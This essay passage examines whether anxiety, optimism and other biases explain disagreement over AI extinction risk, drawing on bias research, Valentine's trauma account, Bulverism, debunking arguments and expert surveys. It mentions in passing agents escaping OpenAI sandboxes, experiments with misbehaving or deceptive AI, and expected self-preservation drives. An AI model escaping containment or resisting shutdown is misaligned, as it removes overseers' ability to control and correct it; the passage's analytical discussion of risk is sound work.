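Gowers's account of his own resistance to thinking about AI is a clear example of avoidance, but few people report it so openly. Kube and colleagues suggest that ignoring bad news about the climate may be a way of avoiding a threat. In their larger study, people who gave more weight to good news reported less environmentally friendly behaviour four weeks later. We would expect this result if they were avoiding a threat, but also if they had calmly concluded that the problem was less urgent.

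Concerned people may have the opposite motive, since believing in a catastrophe gives special importance to those trying to prevent it. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, participants in Billet and colleagues' research who felt they had personal control over the end of the world were more willing to accept dramatic government and economic interventions. Billet told DW that people can better tolerate distressing threats if they believe that their actions matter and that a utopia will follow. A sense of importance could therefore help someone live with a high p(doom), but the survey can't show whether it leads anyone to adopt one, because the researchers only measured what people already believed.

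Sceptics can feel important too. An engineer who is helping to build AI and expects it to cure most diseases has a role at least as flattering as that of a researcher trying to prevent extinction.

### Strange conclusions and loyalty to a group

Human extinction caused by machines sounds like the plot of a film, and some people may reject it for that reason alone. Most predictions of the end of the world have been wrong, so it is reasonable to demand good evidence for another. Dislike of strange conclusions becomes a bias when it would lead a person to reject the claim whatever the evidence. Taking such a claim seriously can also invite ridicule. Constantin reports that within days of the Anthropic resignation, tech workers were copying the format of the post as a joke and replacing the line about extinction with absurd ones.

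A view that is normal in one group can seem strange in another, so someone whose friends and colleagues all worry about AI may find it awkward to say that the risk is 0.1%. Kumar and colleagues describe similar pressure among left-leaning intellectuals, for whom opposing AI can be a sign of solidarity and defending it can provoke a pile-on, but they offer no measurements. In AE Studio's survey, effective altruists overestimated how promising their peers considered work on AI risk, which hints that people may be conforming to a consensus that is weaker than they think.

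The wish to be proved right can affect anyone who has taken a public position. In 2023, Ng put the chance of extinction within a century at about one in 10 million, and he was making much the same argument three years later. Amodei has been warning about AI since at least 2013. Alexander is right that this history is evidence against a financial motive, but someone who felt bound by earlier statements would also keep repeating them, as would someone who had been right all along.

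Changes of mind are more informative. Hinton and Bengio both began warning about AI in 2023, although staying quiet would have been better for them financially and more consistent with their earlier views. But these are only two famous cases, and a fair comparison would also count people who became less worried. Many people who worry about AI risk also look forward to the benefits of a safe superintelligence, so they have a strong reason to want the sceptics to be right.

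### The bias blind spot

People notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, a term from a 2002 paper by Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross. In their surveys, people rated themselves less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport.

Some of those people may have been right about themselves, so the follow-up experiments are stronger evidence. In one, participants rated their own qualities, and many rated themselves better than average, as people commonly do. Pronin and colleagues then described this bias and explained how it could have affected the ratings. Participants who had shown it still insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective. In another, people took a test and explained their results in ways that favoured themselves. They recognised the bias when a peer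 did the same, but considered their own explanations unbiased.

Learning about a bias may not remove it. Kube and colleagues showed some participants a video about errors in judging risk and part of a talk by Sharot on optimism bias. Watching these had no significant effect on how the participants weighed good and bad news about the climate.

A sceptic who reads Ng's list will probably think of concerned people who fit it more easily than they will notice the same rewards among sceptics. Concerned people are likely to do the reverse with a list of financial interests in AI. How obvious the other side's motives seem is therefore a poor guide to how strong they are.

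### Whether the explanations cancel out

Each side can explain the other's view by its motives and biases. Ignoring all these explanations and returning to the original estimates is justified only for the middle of the range, and only if the biases are equally strong.

Suppose bias has lowered the sceptics' typical estimate to 0.12% and raised the concerned group's to 20%. The table shows both estimates after removing biases of different sizes, which are invented and measured in log-odds. The last column gives the midpoint between the two corrected estimates on the log-odds scale.

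| Bias removed from sceptics | Bias removed from concerned | Sceptics' estimate | Concerned group's estimate | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.12% | 20% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33% | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.88% | 13% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.20% | 3.3% | 0.8% |

If both groups are equally biased, the halfway point stays at 1.7%, although both should still move towards it. If one group is more biased, the halfway point could be 3.5% or 0.8%, depending on which group it is. The biases also might not point in opposite directions. An employee with shares in an AI company and friends who fear AI has reasons to lean both ways. If optimism bias does apply to extinction, it could lower everyone's estimate.

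Counting the accusations can't settle which group is more biased, because one strong motive may matter more than five weak ones. Researchers would have to measure the same biases in both groups and how much each one shifts estimates of AI risk. For example, they could give sceptics and concerned people the belief-updating task with new evidence about AI, and track how people's estimates change as they join or leave AI companies.

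## When a psychological explanation counts against a belief

Valentine, the LessWrong writer who traces worry about AI to trauma, has given the fullest version of the anxiety explanation. He knows the people who worry about AI well, and is partly describing himself. In 2012 he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which trained people in the LessWrong community to reason better, and he left in 2018. He writes that two years later he realised he had been using fear of the end of the world like an addictive drug.

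### Valentine's account

In 2022 Valentine wrote a post for readers who wanted a way out of what he called a game. He argued that the players carry a pain that has nothing to do with AI. Thinking about the apocalypse distracts them from the pain without removing it, much as drink distracts an alcoholic, and the body's fight-or-flight response makes the threat feel urgent. By his test, if your heart is racing but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you are not seeing your situation accurately. He advised readers to "get sober" by attending to their bodily sensations before returning to AI.

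Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) gives a more detailed mechanism. He suggests that some people went without comfort as infants, before they had any concept of a person or an object. They couldn't store the pain as a memory of something that happened, so it affected how the whole world looked to them. As adults they describe the world as horrifying, which is a kind of crying. When others with similar histories agree, it feels a little like being heard. But the infant's pain still hasn't been comforted, so the next description has to be worse. A group of such people will gradually agree that everyone is doomed, and can do so without lying because there are real problems to point to.

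Catastrophe would then seem closer every year, much as a Shepard tone, a looping sound, seems to rise in pitch forever. Valentine told readers he wasn't attached to the details about infancy. His broader claim is that frightening predictions spread partly because they are frightening.

He also conceded that AI poses a real problem, and his best guess was that the doom was "exaggerated but not fabricated". He put the chance that AI risk is only psychological projection just above zero. He admitted that if his account was wrong, people might struggle to prove it, so anyone confident in their view of AI could reasonably ignore him.

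Valentine therefore proposed a test. If the situation in January 2028 still felt "basically like it does today", people on LessWrong should stop and consider whether emotion was distorting their judgement. He chose the date because *AI 2027* had described specific events that readers could check by then.

### The replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that 2028 was far too early. Most of the people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and by his rough count about 80% of recorded predictions gave no reason to expect a disaster by 2028. Even the *AI 2027* team thought 2027 was somewhat too soon.

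A short calculation shows how little a quiet 2028 would tell us. Take someone with a p(doom) of 20% who thinks that a catastrophe, if one is coming, has a one-in-five chance of arriving before 2028. If nothing happens by then, the estimate should become:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 17%

A person whose estimate fell only from 20% to 17% might look stubborn to Valentine, but would have responded correctly. Another reader pointed out that an uneventful 2028 would mainly be evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, and little evidence about how dangerous it will be.

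Valentine accepted that the date was worse than he had thought. He still wanted to know what observation could reveal an emotional distortion by 2028, because a theory nobody can check for a decade reminded him of astrology.

One reader thought people could already check whether fear is directing attention in AI safety, by comparing how gripping each topic is with how useful it is. Predictions of when powerful AI will arrive are more gripping than useful, and the reverse is true of interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside AI models. If fear is directing people's attention, we would expect them to spend too much time on the predictions. The reader's impression was that Valentine's account fitted one group in AI safety, probably the majority, and was wrong about the rest. Nobody in the thread collected any data. The idea could be turned into a study, but people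 would first have to agree on how useful each topic is.

Other readers said they felt no dread. One thought a catastrophe before 2030 was quite plausible, yet usually drifted towards relaxing until an OpenAI announcement interrupted. Another had worked equally hard since 2015 and described their mood as "not especially dour". Conversely, one person who had lived with an anxiety disorder wasn't very worried about AI, and another felt more traumatised than most of the community but expected powerful AI to arrive much later than most of the community did.

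Taken at face value, these reports show that dread is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high estimate of the risk. They can't show how common dread is. They are also limited evidence against a theory about pain that people hide from themselves, since a person hiding such pain could sincerely report feeling fine.

Another reply suggested giving concerned people the PANAS, a short standard questionnaire about positive and negative feelings, and tracking their heart rates with smartwatches. Researchers could see whether people felt worse after becoming convinced of the risk, and whether those who took up exercise or meditation became less convinced. The second comparison would be more useful, especially if researchers chose at random who exercised. If exercise lowered people's estimates of the risk when they had learned nothing new about AI, their feelings had probably been raising those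 estimates. Valentine liked the idea but said he was poorly suited to carry it out.

One reader replied bluntly that building a superintelligence without a reliable way to control it is dangerous, regardless of whether Hinton and Bengio were held as babies. Another found the talk of trauma "too much like Bulverism".

### Lewis and the genetic fallacy

C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, invented the word "Bulverism" in the 1940s for assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how they came to be wrong, without first refuting them. He named it after an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies that her husband only says so because he is a man, and the boy concludes that he will never need to refute anyone.

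Lewis's rule was to show that a person is wrong before explaining why. His example was a bank account. If I believe that I have a large balance, you may suspect wishful thinking, but you can't find out whether I'm right by studying my psychology; you have to do the sum. My wishes may help to explain a mistake in my arithmetic, but they are irrelevant if there isn't one.

Bulverism usually involves the genetic fallacy, which means concluding that a belief is false because of how someone came to hold it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Daydreams are a poor source of chemistry, but chemists confirmed the structure by experiment. Similarly, a person might first fear AI because of a film and still be right.

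If a sceptic's only argument is that people worried about AI are neurotic, the argument fails, but the risk may still be low. A worried person who treats such remarks as evidence for a high p(doom) is also making a mistake.

Valentine avoids the crudest form of Bulverism because he doesn't infer that AI is harmless. But he does think that people who are worried about AI exaggerate, and he told a reader that he hadn't reached this view by refuting their arguments. To that extent he is explaining an error that he hasn't shown. He defended himself by saying that he wanted to find signs that would show whether he was right, which Bulver would never have done.

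Valentine also gave a reason for setting the arguments aside. People would find arguments for doom compelling in a world heading for an AI catastrophe, but also in a world where frightened people had talked themselves into expecting one. So, he said, we can't tell which world we are in from how compelling the arguments seem.

One reader replied that the two worlds aren't true alternatives. People might be terrified or calm whether or not AI is dangerous, so there are four possibilities, and learning that people are terrified rules out only the two in which they are calm. That leaves open whether AI is dangerous, which is what people want to know. Their terror does make some of the evidence less reliable, and a listener should allow for that.

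Valentine is right that a feeling of conviction is weak evidence, but some evidence doesn't depend on one group's feelings. Another reader mentioned experiments in which AI systems had misbehaved, and a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, in which many AI researchers outside the LessWrong community called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The reader argued that this evidence should still count unless the emotional distortion is overwhelming. That seems correct, though the argument is stronger for the experiments than for the statement, since the researchers who signed it may have been frightened too.

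Lewis's rule is harder to follow for AI risk than for a bank account, because nobody can finish the calculation. Most people can't even check the parts that experts have completed, so they have to decide how far to trust someone else's judgement, and facts about that person then become relevant.

### When a remark about the person is fair

An ad hominem answers a claim by pointing to a feature of the person who makes it. The philosopher Douglas Walton argued that this is sometimes reasonable, though textbooks often list it as a fallacy. Suppose a lawyer shows that a witness to a bank robbery is short-sighted. This isn't direct evidence about who robbed the bank, but the jury should take the witness less seriously because the testimony depends on the witness's eyesight.

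Walton proposed questions for judging attacks on the person making a claim. Is the allegation about the person well supported? Is it relevant to the discussion? Does the critic conclude that the claim deserves less weight, or that everyone should reject it regardless of other evidence?

LeCun's remark about "paranoia" does badly on the first of these. He offered Forlini no measurement of anyone's anxiety, and surveys have given conflicting results on whether effective altruists are unusually neurotic. The remark could be relevant if he were asking people not to defer to effective altruists, but it would be irrelevant as a reply to an argument that anyone can examine, such as one about the security of the sandboxes that OpenAI's agents escaped.

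Some attacks also leave the target no way to respond. In 1864 John Henry Newman complained that an opponent had "poisoned the wells" by calling him a liar in advance, so that readers would distrust whatever he said in his own defence. Valentine came close to this in his 2022 post when he told readers that their need for an answer about the real AI problem came from their addiction to the game. Whether a reader objected or agreed, the response would then have counted as evidence of addiction.

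His later post is fairer. One reader explained in the comments that it is almost impossible to answer a critic who says, "You are caught in a trauma narrative, so I won't discuss your arguments." But if the critic says, "You may have good reasons, but from here I can't tell them apart from a frightening idea that spreads easily," the other person can answer by giving the reasons.

### Debunking arguments

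Philosophers have tried to say exactly when the cause of a belief undermines it. Guy Kahane's account of debunking arguments, published in 2011, has two premises. One names the cause of the belief. The other says that this cause is "off track", meaning that it doesn't respond to whether the belief is true. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, which is weaker than saying that it is false and so avoids the genetic fallacy. Applied to AI, the argument would be:

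1. Anxiety explains why this person has a high p(doom).
2. Anxiety would have led to a high p(doom) whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. So this person's p(doom) is unjustified.

The first premise is rarely true without qualification. If anxiety explains only part of an estimate, the argument can undermine only that part. In the earlier illustration, being one standard deviation more anxious than average raised a person's estimate by 0.4 units of log-odds. If that person says 20%, removing the effect gives about 14%. The proper response to a bias of known size is to correct for it, and most sceptics would still consider the corrected figure far too high.

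The second premise can fail when anxiety affects what people study rather than what they conclude. A nervous resident of the town below the dam may be the only one who reads the inspection report. Her anxiety is then part of why she expects the dam to fail, but she would have stopped worrying if she had read that the dam was sound, so her belief does respond to the dam's condition. The belief of someone who would have kept worrying after a good report does not, but the two people can be hard to tell apart when the report is bad.

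A belief can be justified even if the person would have held it had it been false. I left my house this morning and believe it is still standing. I would believe this even if it had burned down ten minutes ago, because nobody would have told me yet, but my belief is still reasonable. In 2010, Roger White examined challenges of the form "you just believe that because ..." and argued that many of them have less force than they appear to. Learning what caused a belief matters when it gives a person a reason to think they are unreliable, and most such challenges don't provide one.

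Another objection is that debunking arguments prove too much. Every belief has causes, and most of us would have different opinions about politics, religion and morality if we had grown up elsewhere. If causes of that kind were enough to discredit a belief, they would discredit almost all of our beliefs. Kahane similarly argues that people who use evolution to debunk a few moral intuitions they dislike have trouble explaining why the same argument doesn't debunk the rest, including their own.

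Lewis raised the objection against the Freudians and Marxists of his day, who treated religious belief as a product of hidden wishes or economic interests. Downing, in *C. S. Lewis Among the Postmodernists*, quotes his reply that they had "sawn off the branch they were sitting on". Freudianism and Marxism are systems of thought, so they have psychological and economic causes too. If those causes don't discredit them, similar causes needn't discredit Christianity. Unbelief can also be explained as a neurosis as easily as belief can. Downing describes an essay in which Paul Vitz applied Freud's method to Voltaire, Freud and other well-known atheists, and found that each had an unusually troubled relationship with his or her father.

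The same reversal applies to AI risk. If anxiety discredits people who are worried about AI, a calm temperament should discredit the sceptics. A hostile reader could likewise say that Valentine sees addiction to doom everywhere because he was addicted to it himself. That would not refute his account, just as his diagnosis does not refute other people's arguments.

Amia Srinivasan has suggested one way to resist general doubt. Some people are lucky that their upbringing or temperament made them sensitive to something real. If AI is dangerous, nervous people may have been lucky in this sense because they noticed early, but if it isn't, the calm people were lucky. We can't tell which group was lucky just from how they came to their beliefs.

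A debunking argument can avoid counting against everyone's beliefs equally if it relies on a difference in accuracy. Suppose researchers found that anxious forecasters had given hundreds of past dangers a 30% chance each, and only 10% had occurred, while calm forecasters had been about right. This would be a reason to trust the anxious forecasters less than the calm ones. The evidence would be weaker for forecasts of extinction, which nobody can score, than for forecasts of dangers like the ones in the study.

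### Argument and testimony

An expert who warns about AI may be offering an argument, testimony or both. Listeners can examine the reasons in an argument for themselves, but to accept testimony they have to rely on the expert's judgement. Anxiety affects the two differently, as a calculation shows.

Suppose a listener puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. An expert then raises the alarm. By Bayes' rule, the listener should multiply the odds by the ratio of two probabilities:

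new odds = old odds × P(alarm if AI is dangerous) / P(alarm if it isn't)

A calm expert would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. The alarm is 8 times as likely if the danger is real, so a listener who starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, moves to odds of 8 to 19, or about 30%. An anxious expert would raise it 95% of the time if the danger is real and 80% if it isn't. That alarm is only about 1.19 times as likely if the danger is real, so the same listener moves from 5% to about 6%. The anxious expert is more likely to notice a real danger, but the warning carries little information because the expert would probably have given it even if there were no danger.

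The table adds a placid expert, who seldom raises the alarm about anything. All the rates are invented.

| Expert | Alarm if dangerous | Alarm if not | Listener after an alarm | Listener after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Anxious | 95% | 80% | 6% | 1.3% |
| Placid | 20% | 5% | 17% | 4.2% |

If the anxious expert studies AI and is not alarmed, that should reassure the listener almost as much as hearing the same from the calm expert. The placid expert's reassurance lowers the estimate only from 5% to 4.2%, so it should count for very little. Someone who discounts warnings from nervous people should also discount reassurance from people who are never nervous.

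An expert who raises false alarms 80% of the time is an extreme case. If we add the 0.4 units of log-odds from the earlier illustration to the calm expert, the chance of an alarm becomes about 86% when the danger is real and 14% when it isn't. After hearing the alarm, the listener then puts the probability of danger at 24% instead of 30%. On these assumptions, an ordinary difference in anxiety would justify a modest discount.

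Suspicion alone can weaken a warning more than that. If the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the expert is the extremely anxious kind, the warning raises their estimate from 5% to only 9%. Even a 10% suspicion lowers the resulting estimate from 30% to 20%. A false accusation of paranoia can therefore make listeners discount a warning, so it matters whether the accuser has evidence.

It would take about 12 anxious experts, each reaching a view independently, to move the listener as far as one calm expert does. If they reached their views by listening to one another, as Valentine believes many on LessWrong did, they would move the listener even less. Calm sceptics who trained in the same laboratories and read the same people aren't fully independent either, so their agreement also counts for less.

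Now suppose the expert also explains the argument behind the alarm, and the listener can check every step. The listener decides that an argument this good would be four times as likely to exist if AI were dangerous than if it were not. The odds become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%, whether the expert was calm or anxious. If the argument was the expert's only reason for concern, the expert's concern adds no further evidence, because the listener has already counted that reason.

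In practice, listeners can check only some of the steps in an expert's argument. They also rely on the expert to mention counterarguments, and an anxious expert may have looked harder for reasons to worry than for reasons not to. Listeners can correct for this by reading someone who disagrees. If an argument has held up when checked, it would be a mistake to discount it because of who found it.

### How far a p(doom) is testimony

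A percentage given without reasons is almost pure testimony. A listener who knows only that LeCun says 0.01% and Yampolskiy says 99.9% has to judge the figures by what they know of the two men and their records. Temperament is then relevant, along with expertise, incentives and any general tendency towards optimism.

Breaking the figure into parts lets a listener assess some of it as argument. If someone uses Growiec and Prettner's formula, a listener can ask about each of the four probabilities and examine the answers. But eventually the speaker will have no further reasons to give. Two people may agree about every experiment on AI deception and still have to judge what those experiments imply for systems that don't exist yet. A listener can take that judgement only as testimony, and for a subject this uncertain it may account for much of the number.

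Some estimates also reflect other people's views. Hinton's 10–20% already allows for the views of people who disagree with him, so averaging it with the sceptics' estimates counts the sceptics twice. His original figure of over 50% is more useful to someone collecting independent testimony, even if the lower figure is closer to what he thinks people should believe.

*varieties of doom*, an essay on a LessWrong mirror site, criticises the habit of using p(doom) to find out whether someone takes AI risk seriously. It describes a routine in which a person laughs at an opponent whose figure is too low, or, if the figure is something like 5%, asks how the opponent can justify gambling with everyone's lives. Anyone who expects this treatment has a reason to choose a figure for its effect on the audience, and a figure chosen that way is less informative about AI.

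The essay also offers a psychological explanation. Its author thinks discussion rarely changes people's minds about AI risk because "doom" covers several interlocking outcomes, and a person who stops believing in one moves their anxiety to another. This may happen, but someone with several separate reasons for concern would behave in much the same way. If four independent routes to catastrophe each have a probability of about 5.4%, the chance of at least one is about 20%. Ruling one out lowers that to about 15%. An opponent who had just won that argument might think the person was just clinging to doom. It would help to ask beforehand how much of the 20% depends on each route, because a person who then refused to lower their estimate at all would be harder to defend.

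Behaviour is another possible check on whether people believe the probabilities they state. Valentine had heard people on LessWrong say that there was no point in saving for retirement. But paying into a pension is little evidence that someone with a p(doom) of 50% doesn't mean it, because they still have an even chance of needing the money. It would be stronger evidence if someone claimed to be 99% sure of extinction within ten years and still made all the same long-term plans as their neighbours.

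### What a fair psychological challenge needs

A person who wants to discount someone's p(doom) because of anxiety has several things to establish.

1. The person is anxious, according to evidence other than their p(doom). Otherwise the critic is reasoning in a circle, using the worry about AI to prove the anxiety and the anxiety to dismiss the worry.
2. Anxiety raises estimates of this kind, by an amount that the critic can at least roughly state.
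3. The change makes the estimates less accurate. A nervous person who corrects for everyone else's complacency may be closer to the truth.
4. The critic has applied the same test to people who share the critic's own view.
5. Some possible evidence would count against the diagnosis, and the person's denial doesn't count in its favour.
6. The conclusion is only that the person's testimony deserves less weight, and the critic still answers the arguments.

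LeCun's charge of paranoia meets almost none of these conditions. Valentine's 2025 post meets more of them. He looked for evidence that could prove him wrong, and he didn't treat his account as a reason to think AI safe. But he had no measurements of the people he was describing, no estimate of how far fear had shifted their views, and no comparison with people who aren't worried. The mood questionnaire his reader proposed could begin to supply the measurements, and the comparison too if sceptics also filled it in.

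## What the two sides say they disagree about

When concerned people and sceptics explain their estimates of AI risk, they mostly talk about how quickly AI will improve, whether it will have goals of its own, and whether people will be able to correct its mistakes. Researchers have collected these reasons from surveys and interviews. The more of the disagreement these reasons explain, the less is left for temperament to explain. But people don't always know why they believe something, so a reason they sincerely give may not be the one that convinced them.

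### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Fewer than a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

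Participants rated how well they knew eight concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four came from ordinary machine learning, such as logistic regression. The other four came from AI safety:

- the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values;
- scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people;
- instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on;
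- coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

Participants also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

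The clusters also differed over when to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 on average, while those who wanted AGI never to be built rated it 1.8.

Many participants didn't fit neatly into either camp. Among participants, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. These answers are compatible, since someone may put the risk at 1%, think most warnings exaggerate it, and still want researchers to work on it.

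The least concerned participants were the least familiar with AI safety. Only 21% of all participants knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Among those who knew scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

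The link is weaker than this contrast suggests. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so the two shared about 5% of their variation, hardly more than the 3.7% for sadness and negative views of AI. A few safety researchers may also account for much of the correlation, because their job requires them to know the terms and attracts people who are concerned about AI risk. Their average ratings are all multiples of a seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

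### Whether familiarity persuades people

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which would also produce a correlation between worry and knowledge of the research.

Field's survey included an experiment that could help separate the two explanations. Participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Five minutes of reading also teaches people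 much less than they would learn by studying the field.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a longer exposure to the arguments. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and newcomers' estimates changed the most.

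| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

These results show that arguments can change people's estimates within about an hour, which is hard to attribute to a lasting trait such as anxiety. However, the audience answered just after hearing Soares speak and may have felt some pressure to agree. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted. A talk by LeCun might have moved the same newcomers in the other direction.

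The event can't show whether worried people seek out the arguments. Audience members who already knew the arguments and those who didn't started with similar estimates, but they had all chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. People who knew the arguments and found them silly, and people who had never thought about AI risk, probably stayed at home.

Some people know the arguments for AI risk well and remain optimistic. In 2020, an edition of the Alignment Newsletter summarised conversations with four researchers who expected people to solve AI safety "by default", one of whom was the newsletter's writer. They found the traditional arguments fairly unconvincing and thought sudden jumps in AI's abilities unlikely. Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain optimism like theirs, though it may explain why many machine-learning researchers are unconcerned.

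### Where podcast guests' arguments diverge

In surveys, people choose from statements someone else has written. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) instead studied what guests argued in their own words on the Lex Fridman podcast, where interviews about AI often last two or three hours. A 2026 revision covers all but two of the first 493 episodes.

The researchers used AI language models to process the transcripts. At most stages two models worked independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

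1. The models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects.
2. They listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one, including unstated premises that the conclusion needs.
3. They sorted the conclusions by topic and labelled each one optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
4. They paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and asked whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for the premises that conflicted.
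5. They decided which of these conflicts were roots, meaning that they didn't depend on any other conflict between the two guests.

Truong and colleagues classify premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral, and divide the factual ones into forecasts and claims about the present or past. The table shows how often each kind was at the root of a disagreement about existential risk. The last column shows the share we would expect if each kind led to disagreement in proportion to how often the guests used it.

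| Kind of premise | Example | Share of roots | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Making AI better also makes it safer | 40% | 29% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 26% | 11% |
| Present or past fact | New technologies have always led to countermeasures | 19% | 39% |
| Moral or evaluative | Extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof | 11% | 17% |
| Definitional | Claims that nobody can test are not science | 4% | 5% |

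Many of the causal disputes are about design and emergence. Sceptics tend to think that engineers can decide how an AI system will behave and improve it step by step. Concerned guests expect complex systems to develop behaviour that their designers could not foresee. Truong and colleagues describe this as a disagreement about the limits of human reasoning.

LeCun, for example, compared AI to jet engines, which engineers made safe over decades of small improvements, while Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven conflicts between their arguments, three of which were root disagreements: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. Neither man thinks human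 extinction would be acceptable.

The method alone does not explain the low share of moral disagreements, because 30% of the roots of the guests' disagreements about AI and human relationships were evaluative. One example was whether comfort from an artificial companion is as valuable as comfort from a person.

The percentages are less exact than they look. The 7,477 pairs about existential risk reuse the same 193 conclusions, so a few guests with distinctive arguments can affect thousands of comparisons. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check whether the models had labeled the right conflicts as roots.

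More importantly, the method could not have found anxiety even if it was there. Podcast guests give arguments they expect listeners to respect, and few would say they believe in a catastrophe because they are nervous. Some guests did offer psychological explanations for other people's views. One attributed talk of extinction to male scientists' fear of losing their status to a smarter machine. Six argued that people underestimate the danger because they are complacent or find it too unsettling to face.

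### Why a main worry is not a probability

Surveys seem to conflict over how seriously AI researchers take existential risk. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares note. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked a different question in the summer of 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, only 3.4% were about existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

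Both results can be right. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still name misinformation, because she is certain that AI is already spreading it and she knows what to do about it. Another researcher who puts the chance of extinction at only 0.1% might name extinction, because nothing else would be as bad. A question that allows only one answer also doesn't show what each researcher would have put second.

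The 3.4% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%), all of which can be part of an existential catastrophe. Together with the 3.4%, these add up to 10.4%, although the combined share of answers is lower if some were counted in more than one category.

Like Gold, O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating such probabilities as expert forecasts. They think the probabilities hide how uncertain researchers are. But their own question can't show that researchers think extinction is unlikely.

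In their survey, researchers' beliefs about AI's future were related to what they worried about. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable. Around 5% of this group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the others. Those who agreed were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. General fearfulness probably doesn't explain both differences, though the people who wanted speed may not have been the ones who worried most about existential risk or alignment.

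### Bensinger's four differences of mindset

In a 2022 survey of researchers who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences, 48% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad long-term effects, such as human extinction. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, thought the field did not behave as if half its members believed this. He suggested four differences of mindset that might explain why they did not seem more alarmed.

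The first distinction is between conservative predictions and conservative decisions. Bensinger borrows Yudkowsky's example of a toll bridge. To be conservative, planners estimating the bridge's revenue assume half the expected number of cars, while engineers calculating its strength assume ten times the expected number, most of them heavy trucks. A researcher who expects AI to have modest effects may feel cautious, but a safety plan based on that forecast would be reckless.

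Bensinger also contrasts people who act early with people who wait for a clear alarm. He thinks no such alarm will come, because people will always be able to dispute the signs of danger. He also thinks nobody wants to be the first to look panicky, so everyone stays calm and is reassured by the others' calm. If he is right, researchers may be calm more because their colleagues are than because of their own temperament.

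People also differ in whether they assume that AGI will be like the systems they already know. AlphaGo, an AI system that plays the board game Go, harmed nobody, but this is reassuring about AGI only if AGI is like AlphaGo in the ways that matter.

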